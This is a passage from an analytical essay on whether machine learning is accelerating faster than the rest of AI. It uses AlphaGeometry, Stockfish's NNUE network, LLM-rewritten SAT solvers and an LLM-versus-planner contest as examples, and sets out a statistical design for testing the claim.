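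However, the symbolic engine produced those 100 million proofs. Trinh and colleagues gave it nearly a billion random sets of starting facts, let it deduce what followed, and traced each conclusion back to the facts it depended on. About 9% of the resulting proofs used an added construction, and the model trained further on those. Without the engine there would have been no training data of this kind and no trained model, so the system should score zero if the engine is removed from both training and the proof search.

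For the claim about acceleration, improvement over time matters more than the final score. AlphaGeometry solved 18 more problems than the older engine. If the new algebra is added first and the language model second, the algebra accounts for 7 of those problems and the language model for the other 11. By that count, more than a third of the progress came from better symbolic reasoning.

### An old method lowers learning's share

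The previous record was 10 of these problems solved, which Trinh and colleagues obtained by running Wu's method for up to 48 hours per problem. Wu Wen-Tsün published this symbolic method in 1978. It turns a geometry problem into polynomial equations and checks algebraically whether the conclusion follows from the premises.

In *Wu's Method can Boost Symbolic AI to Rival Silver Medalists*, Sinha, Prabhu and colleagues (2024) translated the problems by hand for an existing geometry program and found that Wu's method could solve 15 of the 30. It solved 14 within five seconds each on a laptop and the other in three minutes. The real figure might be higher, because the program could not express 4 of the problems.

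Wu's method also solved two problems that AlphaGeometry had missed. Adding it to both sides of the comparison changes learning's share of the credit:

| Symbolic part | Alone | With the language model | Learning's credit by removal | Learning's Shapley value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGeometry's engine | 14 | 25 | 11 | 5.5 |
| The engine and Wu's method | 21 | 27 | 6 | 3 |

The contribution attributed to learning falls by almost half, although the language model is the same in both rows. AlphaGeometry's lead over the best purely symbolic result also shrinks. It solved 15 more problems than the old record of 10, but only 4 more than the combination that solves 21. Sinha and colleagues describe that combination as rivalling a silver medallist, which is slightly generous, since silver medallists averaged 22.9 on these problems and bronze medallists 19.3.

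Much of the apparent gap in 2024 therefore came from comparing a new, well-funded system with neglected software. Sinha and colleagues complain that the old algebraic methods have few implementations, all with serious shortcomings. AlphaGeometry still did better on a broader set of 231 problems. Trinh and colleagues report that it solved 98.7% of them and Wu's method 75%, although their version of Wu's method may have underperformed there too. The engine with hand-written rules solved 92.2%, so the language model added fairly little on ordinary problems.

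AlphaGeometry2 solves 84% of all the olympiad's geometry problems from 2000 to 2024, compared with 54% for the original AlphaGeometry, according to *Gold-medalist Performance in Solving Olympiad Geometry with AlphaGeometry2* (2025). The original's earlier score of 25 out of 30 came from a test that left out problems it could not express. Trinh and colleagues could translate only 75% of the geometry problems they considered into its formal language, even after setting aside combinatorial ones. A better language model alone could not have raised the score to 84%, because researchers also had to extend the formal language, which is symbolic work.

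At the 2024 olympiad, Google DeepMind used AlphaGeometry2 for the geometry problem and AlphaProof for the other five. AlphaProof searches for proofs in Lean, a language that allows a computer to check every step. Lean has a narrower role than AlphaGeometry's symbolic engine, because AlphaProof's learned part proposes steps and Lean mainly checks them. *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning* reports that experts translated those five problems into Lean by hand before AlphaProof could start.

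Some work has also moved away from learning. *Gold-Medal-Level Olympiad Geometry Solving with Efficient Heuristic Auxiliary Constructions* (2025), judging by its title, gets top results by using heuristics to add points, the job that AlphaGeometry gives to its language model. If hand-written rules can choose the points that well, learning's contribution on these problems, measured by removing it, would be close to zero.

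### A neural network inside Stockfish

The strong chess program Stockfish offers a cleaner experiment, because its developers changed how it scores positions but kept its search method. Stockfish looks ahead with alpha-beta search, which skips lines of play that cannot affect the choice of move. Until 2020, it scored the positions it reached with a formula that experts wrote by hand. In August of that year, its developers added a small neural network, called NNUE, that could do the same job. Stockfish's *Introducing NNUE Evaluation* explains that both the network and the old formula provide scores to the same search.

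The next release, Stockfish 12, was about 130 Elo points stronger than its predecessor, according to *Stockfish 12 Released, 130 Elo Points Stronger*, an article on Chess.com. A player rated 130 points above an opponent should score about 68% of the available points in their games. The network still ran on ordinary processors, so the gain didn't depend on graphics chips.

Stockfish's developers credit the 130 points to both the network and associated tuning of the whole engine. According to the Chess Programming Wiki, the network added around 100 points in August 2020, and a change that month gained another 20 by using the network only when the two sides had roughly equal material and the hand-written formula otherwise. This helped partly because the formula was faster, so the old symbolic part still had some value.

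For comparison, the Stockfish project reports that version 14 was at least 400 points ahead of version 7, a top engine in 2016. That is an average gain of about 80 points a year over five years. Subtracting the network's initial 100 points leaves 300, or 60 a year. The switch to the network was therefore a large but not transformative step, worth about 20 months of other progress.

Even this comparison probably understates learning's contribution, because some of the remaining 300 points came from later versions of the network. The developers attribute version 14's more accurate judgement of positions to better ways of designing and training the network. Stockfish's release notes for version 13 list a retrained network, faster code for running it and better search heuristics, but give only a combined figure of at least 35 points.

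If Stockfish were labeled as part of the rest of AI until it added a neural network in August 2020, and as ML afterwards, ML would suddenly gain a world-class chess program, including its search. The best chess program left in the rest of AI would be Stockfish 11, a fixed release. Unless someone built a better engine without a network, the rest of AI's progress in chess would drop from perhaps 60 rating points a year to zero. ML would then appear to be accelerating more than the rest of AI, even though Stockfish's search was still improving.

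As with AlphaGeometry, the older kind of program helped train the learned part. The first network learned from scores that a moderately deep search had assigned to millions of positions.

### Solvers that language models rewrote

In SAT solving, machine learning can improve a program without being part of it. *Autonomous Code Evolution Meets NP-Completeness* (Yu, Liang and colleagues, 2025) describes SATLUTION, a system that used Anthropic's Claude models to rewrite SAT solvers. It started with the code of five solvers from the 2024 SAT Competition. In each cycle, one model planned changes and another edited the code. The new solver then had to compile, run on 115 easy formulas without crashing, and give correct answers on a larger set, with proofs that a separate program could check. A solver that passed then ran on all 400 problems from the 2024 competition, using a cluster of 800 machines,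 and the models used the results to plan the next cycle.

After 70 cycles, Yu and colleagues tested the resulting solvers on the 2025 competition problems, which SATLUTION had not used. On the same machines, the best of them solved 347 problems, the official winner 334 and the runner-up 331. They estimated the total cost at under $20,000, with about $1,900 for the language models and almost all the rest for 90,000 processor hours of testing.

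The result is encouraging, but it comes from the developers' own test. The official list in *The Results of SAT Competition 2025* (Codel, Fazekas and colleagues, 2025) doesn't include SATLUTION. On the organisers' computers, the winner solved 327 problems and the runner-up 321, so scores from the two tests aren't interchangeable.

Yu and colleagues describe the 2025 winners as human-designed, which is also questionable. The team behind the first-placed solver, AE-Kissat-MAB, used language models too. Ding, Luo and colleagues (2025) report in *A Self-Optimizing Framework for SAT Solvers via Population Evolution* that they used DeepSeek-R1 to analyse strategies, ChatGPT-4.5 to generate new ones and Claude 3.7 to write the code. They mostly changed a single function of an existing solver. SATLUTION's narrow win over AE-Kissat-MAB is therefore partly a win over another product of language models.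 Its 16-problem lead over the runner-up is a better guide to what such rewriting can add.

AutoSAT, an earlier system by Sun and co-authors, also used language models to rewrite a solver's heuristics, with more mixed results. It beat the older solver MiniSat, including versions with tuned settings, on 12 of 19 data sets, but beat the much stronger Kissat on only 4.

A finished SATLUTION solver needs no language model. It works by logical deduction, like the solvers it came from, so classifying it by label puts it in the rest of AI and gives ML no credit for its improvement. Testing the finished program by removing its learned part also gives ML no credit, because there is no language model to remove. Crediting ML requires looking at how the solver was developed.

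The choice of which field gets credit can determine whether the claim is true. Suppose solvers had been improving by 20% a year and language models raise this to 30% by writing solver code, while ML's own rate rises from 70% to 75%. If credit goes to the field the finished program belongs to, the rest of AI has accelerated by 10 percentage points and ML by 5, so the claim is false. If ML gets credit for the code its models wrote, the rest of AI has not accelerated and ML has accelerated by at least 5 points, so the claim is true.

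SATLUTION's gains also depended on human work. The fastest gains came in the first 5 to 10 cycles, when it made obvious improvements such as combining the strengths of five solvers that people had already built. Yu and colleagues wrote the correctness checks and the starting rules. In a trial of 20 cycles without those rules, 7 failed and 8 made the solver significantly worse. The models also struggled when run fully automatically, and in later stages people chose the general strategy while the models wrote the code.

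Yu and colleagues don't say how much each change contributed. The changes added more than 10,000 lines of code and depend on each other so heavily that the team found it hard to test any of them separately.

Some solvers also do a little learning of their own. The "MAB" in the 2025 winner's name stands for "multi-armed bandit", a technique that tries several heuristics during a run and increasingly favours whichever is working best. Most people would still call the program a symbolic solver, but strictly speaking, its behaviour depends partly on data.

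In 2026 the competition's organisers created separate categories for AI-generated and AI-tuned solvers, which cannot win the regular prizes, according to SAT Competition's *Competition Tracks*. Every solver in a track faces the same problems on the same machines, so if teams label their solvers honestly, the gap between the regular winner and the best AI-generated solver could become a yearly estimate of what language models add.

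Symbolic ideas are still producing gains too. The regular winner of the 2026 main track combined Kissat with Satsuma, a tool that detects symmetries. For example, if exchanging two variables leaves a formula unchanged, a solver that has ruled out "x true, y false" doesn't need to try "x false, y true". SAtRes' *Our FLoC 2026* (2026), by the group behind the parallel solver Mallob, reports that the group also used Satsuma and won the parallel track by 18 problems.

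### Language models against planners

When a learned system and a symbolic one work separately on the same task, their results can be compared without any of these rules for assigning credit. Planning allows this comparison because a problem's starting point, permitted actions and goal are written in a formal language, and a simple program can check whether a proposed plan works.

Language models used to do very badly at planning. *On the Planning Abilities of Large Language Models* (2023) describes the performance of GPT-3 and BLOOM as "dismal" even in simple, everyday settings where people could easily find a plan.

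The situation has changed since then. In *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025) took eight kinds of problem from the 2023 International Planning Competition, such as running a lift or preparing sandwiches for children with allergies, and generated 45 new problems of each kind. The largest block-stacking problem has 477 blocks, compared with at most 5 in one widely used earlier test.

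The planners had 30 minutes and 8 GiB of memory per problem. Each language model had one attempt and no outside tools. In a second version of the problems, Corrêa and colleagues replaced every meaningful name with a random string, which makes no difference to a planner but removes clues that a language model could use.

| System | Type | Solved with normal names (of 360) | Solved with random names |
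|---|---|---|---|
| LAMA | Planner | 204 | 204 |
| DecStar | Planner | 227 | 227 |
| Scorpion Maidu | Planner | 234 | 234 |
| GPT-3.5 | Language model | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-4.1 | Language model | 20 | 0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Language model | 157 | 93 |
| GPT-5 | Language model | 205 | 152 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Language model | 161 | 142 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Language model | 233 | 203 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Language model | 245 | 231 |

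Gemini 3.1 Pro's lead over Scorpion Maidu, the best planner, is too small to support a firm conclusion. Gemini did better on four kinds of problem and worse on the other four. It solved 44 sandwich problems to the planner's 23, and without those the planner would lead 211 to 201. The planners also date from 2023 or earlier, so they had at least two years less development.

The language models may have been helped by having seen similar problems in training. Even with random names, Gemini 3.1 Pro often recognised four of the eight kinds of problem from their structure. It never recognised the other four kinds, but it still solved all but 7 of the 141 problems of those kinds that it had solved with normal names. Recognising the kind of problem therefore can't explain most of its success.

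The gap between planners and language models is much wider in computing resources. A planner runs on a single processor core and typically solves a problem within seconds. DeepSeek-R1 needs over 1,000 GiB of GPU memory, and Corrêa and colleagues estimate that language models use orders of magnitude more energy and time. They don't give a price per problem, so their results don't allow a comparison on an equal budget. Planners also remain far ahead at finding the shortest plan rather than any plan that works.

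The contest provides limited evidence about acceleration. OpenAI's models went from solving 20 problems with the version released in April 2025 to 205 with the one released in August. Corrêa and colleagues think this jump probably came from training GPT-5 to reason. It looks like the switch to a faster-improving kind of model that appears in Epoch AI's index. Google's models then gained 72 problems in one step and 12 in the next. The symbolic planner Scorpion Maidu, from 2023, solved 30 more problems than LAMA, from 2010, but this single rate of improvement over 13 years can't show whether planners were speeding up.

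Even so, a contest like this gives clearer evidence than comparisons that require dividing credit between methods or converting between units. Both sides attempt the same problems, a program checks every answer, and each solved problem counts equally for either side. Hardware is the main remaining factor to control for.

Few tasks meet these conditions. Planners and SAT solvers are not competitive at recognising photographs, and a formula with millions of variables is too long for most language models to take in. In 2024, Trinh and colleagues compared systems directly on olympiad geometry. GPT-4, writing whole proofs, scored 0, while the best purely symbolic system they tested scored 18, but GPT-4 is now several generations old. In chess, Stockfish 12 performed about as well as Leela Chess Zero, which has a very different history and a much larger neural network, but both programs combine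 a network with search.

Direct contests between learned and symbolic systems may also become rarer because the two do better together. Running both Gemini 3.1 Pro and Scorpion Maidu on every planning problem would solve at least 279 of the 360, compared with 245 for Gemini alone and 234 for Scorpion Maidu alone. If the combined total were exactly 279, removing the language model would reduce it by 45 and removing the planner would reduce it by 34, while their Shapley values would be 145 and 134, respectively.

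## How the claim could be tested

The planning contest is a good model for comparing machine learning with the rest of AI at one point in time. To compare their acceleration, researchers would have to run similar contests with systems from many years and decide beforehand how to judge the result. None of the studies described so far does this for both machine learning and the rest of AI.

### Choices to make before seeing any results

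The researchers would first publish a list of the methods that count as machine learning and those that count as the rest of AI, along with a rule for hybrid systems. If they waited for the results, they could pick whichever rule gave the answer they expected. (For AlphaGeometry, reasonable rules credited learning with anything from 5.5 to all 25 of the solved problems.)

The main analysis could simply leave out hybrids. Stockfish would count as part of the rest of AI up to version 11, and the chess record for the rest of AI would end there rather than showing no progress afterward. A SAT solver would be excluded once its developers used language models to write its code. This rule would leave out some of the best recent programs, so a second analysis would include them.

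The researchers would next choose tasks, which both sides should be able to attempt and a program should be able to check. Fichte and colleagues wanted problems that were not entirely out of reach for solvers from 20 years earlier but still hard enough to give interesting results on new ones. They used a public set, which is fine for solvers, but using one to test language models is risky because they may have seen the answers in training. Corrêa and colleagues avoided that risk by creating new planning problems. The researchers would then keep the chosen set fixed, so that a system from 2010 and one from 2026 face the same problems.

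Few tasks have a long record in both machine learning and the rest of AI. GPT-3.5 solved none of the 360 planning problems, so machine learning's useful record on them covers only 2025 and 2026. A longer comparison would need different tasks for each, such as image recognition for machine learning and SAT solving for the rest of AI. That comparison would be less direct, but it could still measure both by the cost of the computation needed to reach a fixed result.

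### Rerunning old systems

The SAT Museum has shown that rerunning old solvers is practical, although some need repairs. The work on a version of the museum that covers 25 past winners included collecting and patching old programs (Biere, 2023).

Old neural networks can be harder to rerun because many commercial language models run only on computers their developers control, and outsiders lose access when the company withdraws a model. The researchers could test only models that anyone can download, which would miss some record-setting ones, or ask companies to archive their models.

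Every system would run on the same machine, with ordinary processors for solvers and graphics chips for neural networks. The researchers would calculate each system's cost using a fixed hourly price for the chips it used, so falling hardware prices would not affect the results. Performance would be the negative natural logarithm of the cost of reaching a chosen target, such as solving 60% of the tasks. If the best system of 2015 needs $1,000 and the best of 2016 needs $700, performance rises by ln(1,000/700), or 0.36. A system that never solves 60% would get no score, so the researchers would repeat the analysis with a lower target and a higher one.

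Anyone testing the claim would also have to decide how to count the cost of training. A model that costs $10 million to train adds 10 cents of training cost to each problem if it solves 100 million problems, but $10 if it solves only a million. The simplest solution is to report results with and without a share of the training cost.

### The slope-change model

Once each side has a series of scores, the researchers fit this model to them:

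performance = α + βt + γ·max(0, t − τ)

Here t is time in years, α is the starting level, β is the rate of progress before the breakpoint τ, and γ is the change in that rate at τ. The term max(0, t − τ) is zero until the breakpoint and then counts the years since, so the later rate is β + γ. Ho and colleagues fitted two connected lines this way, using only language models. On their scale, capability rose by 0.352 units a year before April 2024 and by 0.689 afterwards, so γ was 0.337.

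The researchers would fit the model separately to ML and to the rest of AI. ML is accelerating more than the rest if γ(ML) is greater than γ(rest). Both fits should use the same breakpoint. With different breakpoints, such as 2012 for ML and 2001 for the solvers, the two values of γ would measure changes in different decades.

To test the claim against AI as a whole, the researchers would also need ML's share of AI before and after the breakpoint. For each period, they would use that share to calculate a weighted average of the rates for ML and the rest of AI. They would then check whether γ(ML) is greater than the change in that average, which includes the composition effect.

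### How long a record the test needs

Every score contains some error, and γ is hard to estimate because it is the difference between two slopes. Suppose there are n evenly spaced scores over T years, the breakpoint is at the midpoint, and the errors are independent with a typical size of σ. If the researchers know the breakpoint, the variance of their estimate of γ is about

192σ²/(nT²)

The 192 comes from how much the term max(0, t − τ) differs from a straight line. The more it differs, the easier it is to tell a change of slope from steady progress. For a break at the midpoint, the average squared difference from the best-fitting line is T²/192, so the variance of the estimated change in slope is 192σ²/(nT²).

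If n = 20 and σ = 0.3 (a typical score is off by a factor of e^0.3, or about 1.35), the variance over 20 years is 192 × 0.09 / (20 × 400), or about 0.0022, and the standard error is its square root, 0.046. The difference γ(ML) − γ(rest) combines two independent errors, so its standard error is √2 times as large, or 0.066. The true difference has to be about 2.8 standard errors, or 0.18, for an 80% chance of a result significant at the 5% level.

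| Length of record, with 20 scores on each side | Smallest difference the test can reliably detect, in log units a year | As a factor |
|---|---|---|
| 20 years | 0.18 | 1.2 |
| 10 years | 0.37 | 1.4 |
| 4 years | 0.92 | 2.5 |

With 20 years of data, the test could reliably detect ML's yearly improvement rising from a factor of 1.7 to about 2.0 while the rest of AI kept its old pace. With four years of data, the factor would have to rise to about 4.3. If ML's yearly improvement in image recognition rose from a factor of 1.72 to about 3, which is a doubling on the logarithmic scale, the test would detect the change in four years of data only a little over a third of the time.

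Waiting for more years of data would help more than collecting more scores from the same four years. Quadrupling the number of scores from that period would only halve the smallest detectable difference, from 0.92 to 0.46.

Recent breaks are especially hard to test. If a fraction b of the record comes after the break, the 192 in the formula becomes 3/(b³(1 − b)³), which is smallest when the break is at the midpoint. Epoch AI and Ho and colleagues found a break dated to April 2024, so only two and a half years of data follow it, an eighth of a 20-year record. With 20 scores on each side, a difference at that date would have to be at least about 0.64 log units a year, or a factor of 1.9, for the test to detect it reliably.

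### When the date is unknown

Researchers can test for a break on a known date with a Chow test, which checks whether allowing a change on that date improves the fit by more than chance would explain. *Testing and Estimating Structural Breaks in Time Series and Panel Data* (2021) describes the usual method for an unknown date, which is to calculate the same statistic for every permitted date and keep the largest value.

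The largest of many test results will often look impressive by chance. If ten unrelated tests each have a 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one false alarm is 40%. Tests at neighbouring dates use much of the same data, so the chance would be lower, but a search across dates still needs a stricter threshold than a single test. *Testing for multiple change-points in macroeconometrics* (2025) recommends always setting the threshold with a bootstrap, which uses the errors in the real data to simulate many records that contain no break. Researchers search each simulated record for a break and set the threshold so that the largest result exceeds it in only 5% of them.

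The method also excludes dates near either end of the record, because too few scores lie on one side of them. If the researchers exclude 15% at each end of a 20-year record, they can't find a break in the last three years, including one in April 2024.

The main test should use a date chosen for some reason other than the scores. Two candidates are 2012, when AlexNet won the ImageNet contest, and September 2024, when OpenAI released the first reasoning models. Neither is completely independent of the data, because people remember these dates partly for the progress that followed.

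The search may also pick out a date when nothing in particular happened. *Detecting acceleration in global mean temperature using supralinear trends* (Vera-Valdés, 2026) proves that, given enough data, a break test will reject a constant rate and find a break even when the rate rises gradually. To allow for this, the researchers could also fit a smooth curve, α + βt + γt², to each side and compare the two values of γ.

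### Errors that persist

Errors in AI scores are probably not independent. If a task set happens to suit one family of solvers, every new version in that family will score too well.

Temperature records have a similar problem, because unusually warm years tend to follow one another. *Changepoint Detection As Model Selection* (2026) estimates a correlation of about 0.53 between successive errors in the global record. After accounting for this correlation, it finds that an apparent recent surge in warming is not statistically significant.

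A correlation of ρ between successive errors multiplies the standard error by about √((1 + ρ)/(1 − ρ)). If AI scores had the same correlation of 0.53, the standard error would grow by a factor of 1.8. The smallest detectable difference over 20 years would rise from 0.18 to about 0.33, or a factor of 1.4 a year. (With only 20 scores, this approximation slightly overstates the effect.) Adding more scores to a short record would help less than the formula suggests, because releases a few weeks apart probably share most of their errors.

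Beaulieu, Gallagher and colleagues (2024) show in *A recent surge in global warming is not detectable yet* how much an unknown date of change and correlated errors can matter together. In one temperature record from 1970 to 2023, the estimated rate of warming was 53% higher after 2012 than before, but it would have had to be more than 100% higher to be statistically detectable. When they deliberately ignored the correlation, their method found several changes in the rate of warming after 1970 that they consider spurious.

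### Allowing for researchers and computation

If γ(ML) turned out to be larger than γ for AI as a whole, the reason might be that ML's methods had become easier to improve, or that ML had attracted more researchers and computers. The test should therefore report both a raw result and one adjusted for the number of researchers and computers.

*Estimating Idea Production* (Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho, 2024) compares progress with effort in two areas of machine learning and two in the rest of AI. It measures effort by the number of people publishing on each subject. Its central quantity, r, is the long-run growth rate of efficiency divided by the long-run growth rate of effort. At r = 2, efficiency grows at twice the rate of effort.

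| Area | Efficiency doubles every | Estimate of r | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computer vision | 9 months | 1.4 | 0.8–2.4 |
| Reinforcement learning (learning by trial and error) | 11 months | 1.6 | 0.5–3.7 |
| SAT solving | 2 years | 3.5 | 1.3–6.9 |
| Linear programming | 6.3 years | 1.1 | 0.2–3.1 |

Computer vision improved much faster than SAT solving, but SAT solving improved more relative to the increase in effort. The simple ratios that Erdil and colleagues also report imply that the number of authors grew by nearly 90% a year in vision and about 9% a year in SAT solving.

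This is weak evidence that solver research is more productive. The intervals overlap, and the SAT estimate relies on a generous interpretation of the contest between old and new solvers. Erdil and colleagues assumed that algorithms had improved as fast as hardware that doubled in speed every two years, or 41% a year. Using the lower estimate from the same contest, 16–20% a year, would cut the simple ratio for SAT from 4.2 to about 2, compared with 1.45 for vision.

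The vision estimate could also be too low. Erdil and colleagues counted only researchers who had published papers labelled both "computer vision" and "deep learning". Few people had published papers with the second label at first, so the count could grow very quickly. Counting all vision researchers would probably give slower growth in effort and a higher r. Neither count includes the computers that researchers use for experiments.

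Adding a term δ·ln(effort) to the slope-change model would make γ measure only the part of the acceleration that effort doesn't explain. But this fails if effort in ML also started growing faster at τ, which is the most likely case. The logarithm of effort then bends at the same point as performance, and data on ML alone can't show how much of the acceleration came from effort. Erdil and colleagues had a similar problem with US productivity. It rose so closely in step with the number of researchers that 67 years of data were only about as useful as three for separating the effect of extra researchers from the growing difficulty of finding new ideas.

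The researchers would have to estimate δ from fields where effort and progress moved less closely together. One possible source is the chess engine Stockfish, because volunteers' computers test proposed changes to it and the project publishes the number of tests per day. Erdil and colleagues found a statistically significant link between testing and progress in Stockfish. Their full model put r at about 0.8, while dividing one growth rate by the other gave 2.4, so the estimate depends heavily on the method of adjustment.

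Any value of δ will be uncertain, so the test should include results for several. For example, if effort in ML started growing 0.4 log units a year faster at the breakpoint, that increase would account for 0.2 log units a year of γ(ML) with δ = 0.5, but only 0.08 with δ = 0.2.

Adjusting for effort can also remove too much. Researchers tend to move into areas that look promising, so growth in effort can be a result of faster progress as well as a cause of it.

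Readers need both the adjusted and unadjusted results because an adjustment can reverse the conclusion. According to Carbon Brief's *Pace of global warming has nearly doubled since 2015, study says*, Foster and Rahmstorf used the same statistical method as Beaulieu but first removed natural variation from the temperatures. They found a significant acceleration, although Vera-Valdés notes that their newer data also included an exceptionally warm year.

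### Checks on the result

The researchers should repeat the analysis with four of their choices changed:

- **Scale.** They could fix the budget and measure the odds of solving a task, instead of fixing the target and measuring the cost. If ML accelerates more on one scale and less on the other, the data don't settle the claim.
- **Task set.** In the chart from Biere for problems from 2022, the three later SAT winners all appear to rank above the 2019 winner. On problems from 2002, the 2019 winner appears to rank first in the chart by Biere, Fleury and colleagues (2023), in *SAT Competition All Time Winners on SAT Competition 2002 Benchmarks*. The same programs show progress after 2019 on one set and none on the other, possibly because developers tune their solvers to recent problems.
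- **Break date.** They could move τ by a year or two in each direction, and also start the record earlier or later. Vera-Valdés found that the choice of starting year affected which temperature records showed a significant acceleration.
- **Credit rule.** They could put the hybrids back and credit them entirely to ML, then entirely to the rest of AI. Most ways of sharing the credit fall between these extremes, so a lead that survives both is unlikely to depend on the rule.

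Researchers should also say in advance which results would count against the claim. Suppose the test estimates that ML accelerated by 0.05 log units a year more than the rest of AI, which is not statistically significant. With 20 years of data and independent errors, the 95% interval runs from −0.08 to 0.18, so a large lead is unlikely. With only four years of data, it runs from −0.59 to 0.69, which is too wide to rule out a large lead for either one.

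### Earlier attempts to track the whole field

Brundage proposed several parts of this test in 2015. He wanted a model of AI progress that treated hardware as a separate variable and measured human effort, for example by funding or by years of research adjusted for quality. He also wanted to account for the help a system needs. Brundage counted it as progress when a non-expert could get a result that used to require a graduate student, even if the score was unchanged.

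His paper describes what such a model should contain but does not fit one to data. He also suggests grouping AI by ability, listing machine learning beside language processing and perception, and acknowledges that these groups depend on each other. To test the claim, someone would have to regroup the results by method.

A 2020 research agenda, also called *Forecasting AI Progress*, drew on experts' views about which questions and methods to prioritise. Its topics included evaluating and modelling progress, but it only listed research ideas and did not measure progress itself.

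The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights organisation, gathered published results on games, images, language, speech and other tasks, and plotted many of them over time in *Measuring the Progress of AI Research* (Eckersley and Nasser, 2017). The paper also suggested rerunning archived systems on a small scale, by giving each year's new questions from the Loebner Prize, an annual chatbot contest, to the best entrants from earlier years.

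The EFF project was active only during 2017, and its main image contest ran from 2010 to 2017. Even with 20 scores on each side, a seven-year record could reliably detect only differences of at least about 0.53 log units (a factor of 1.7) a year. The project also had little to compare machine learning with. It covered chess, but its table of contents had no heading for planning, theorem proving or constraint solving. Eckersley and Nasser preferred measures of whether software is "able to learn to do X" from a given kind of training data, which a SAT solver cannot meet however fast it becomes.
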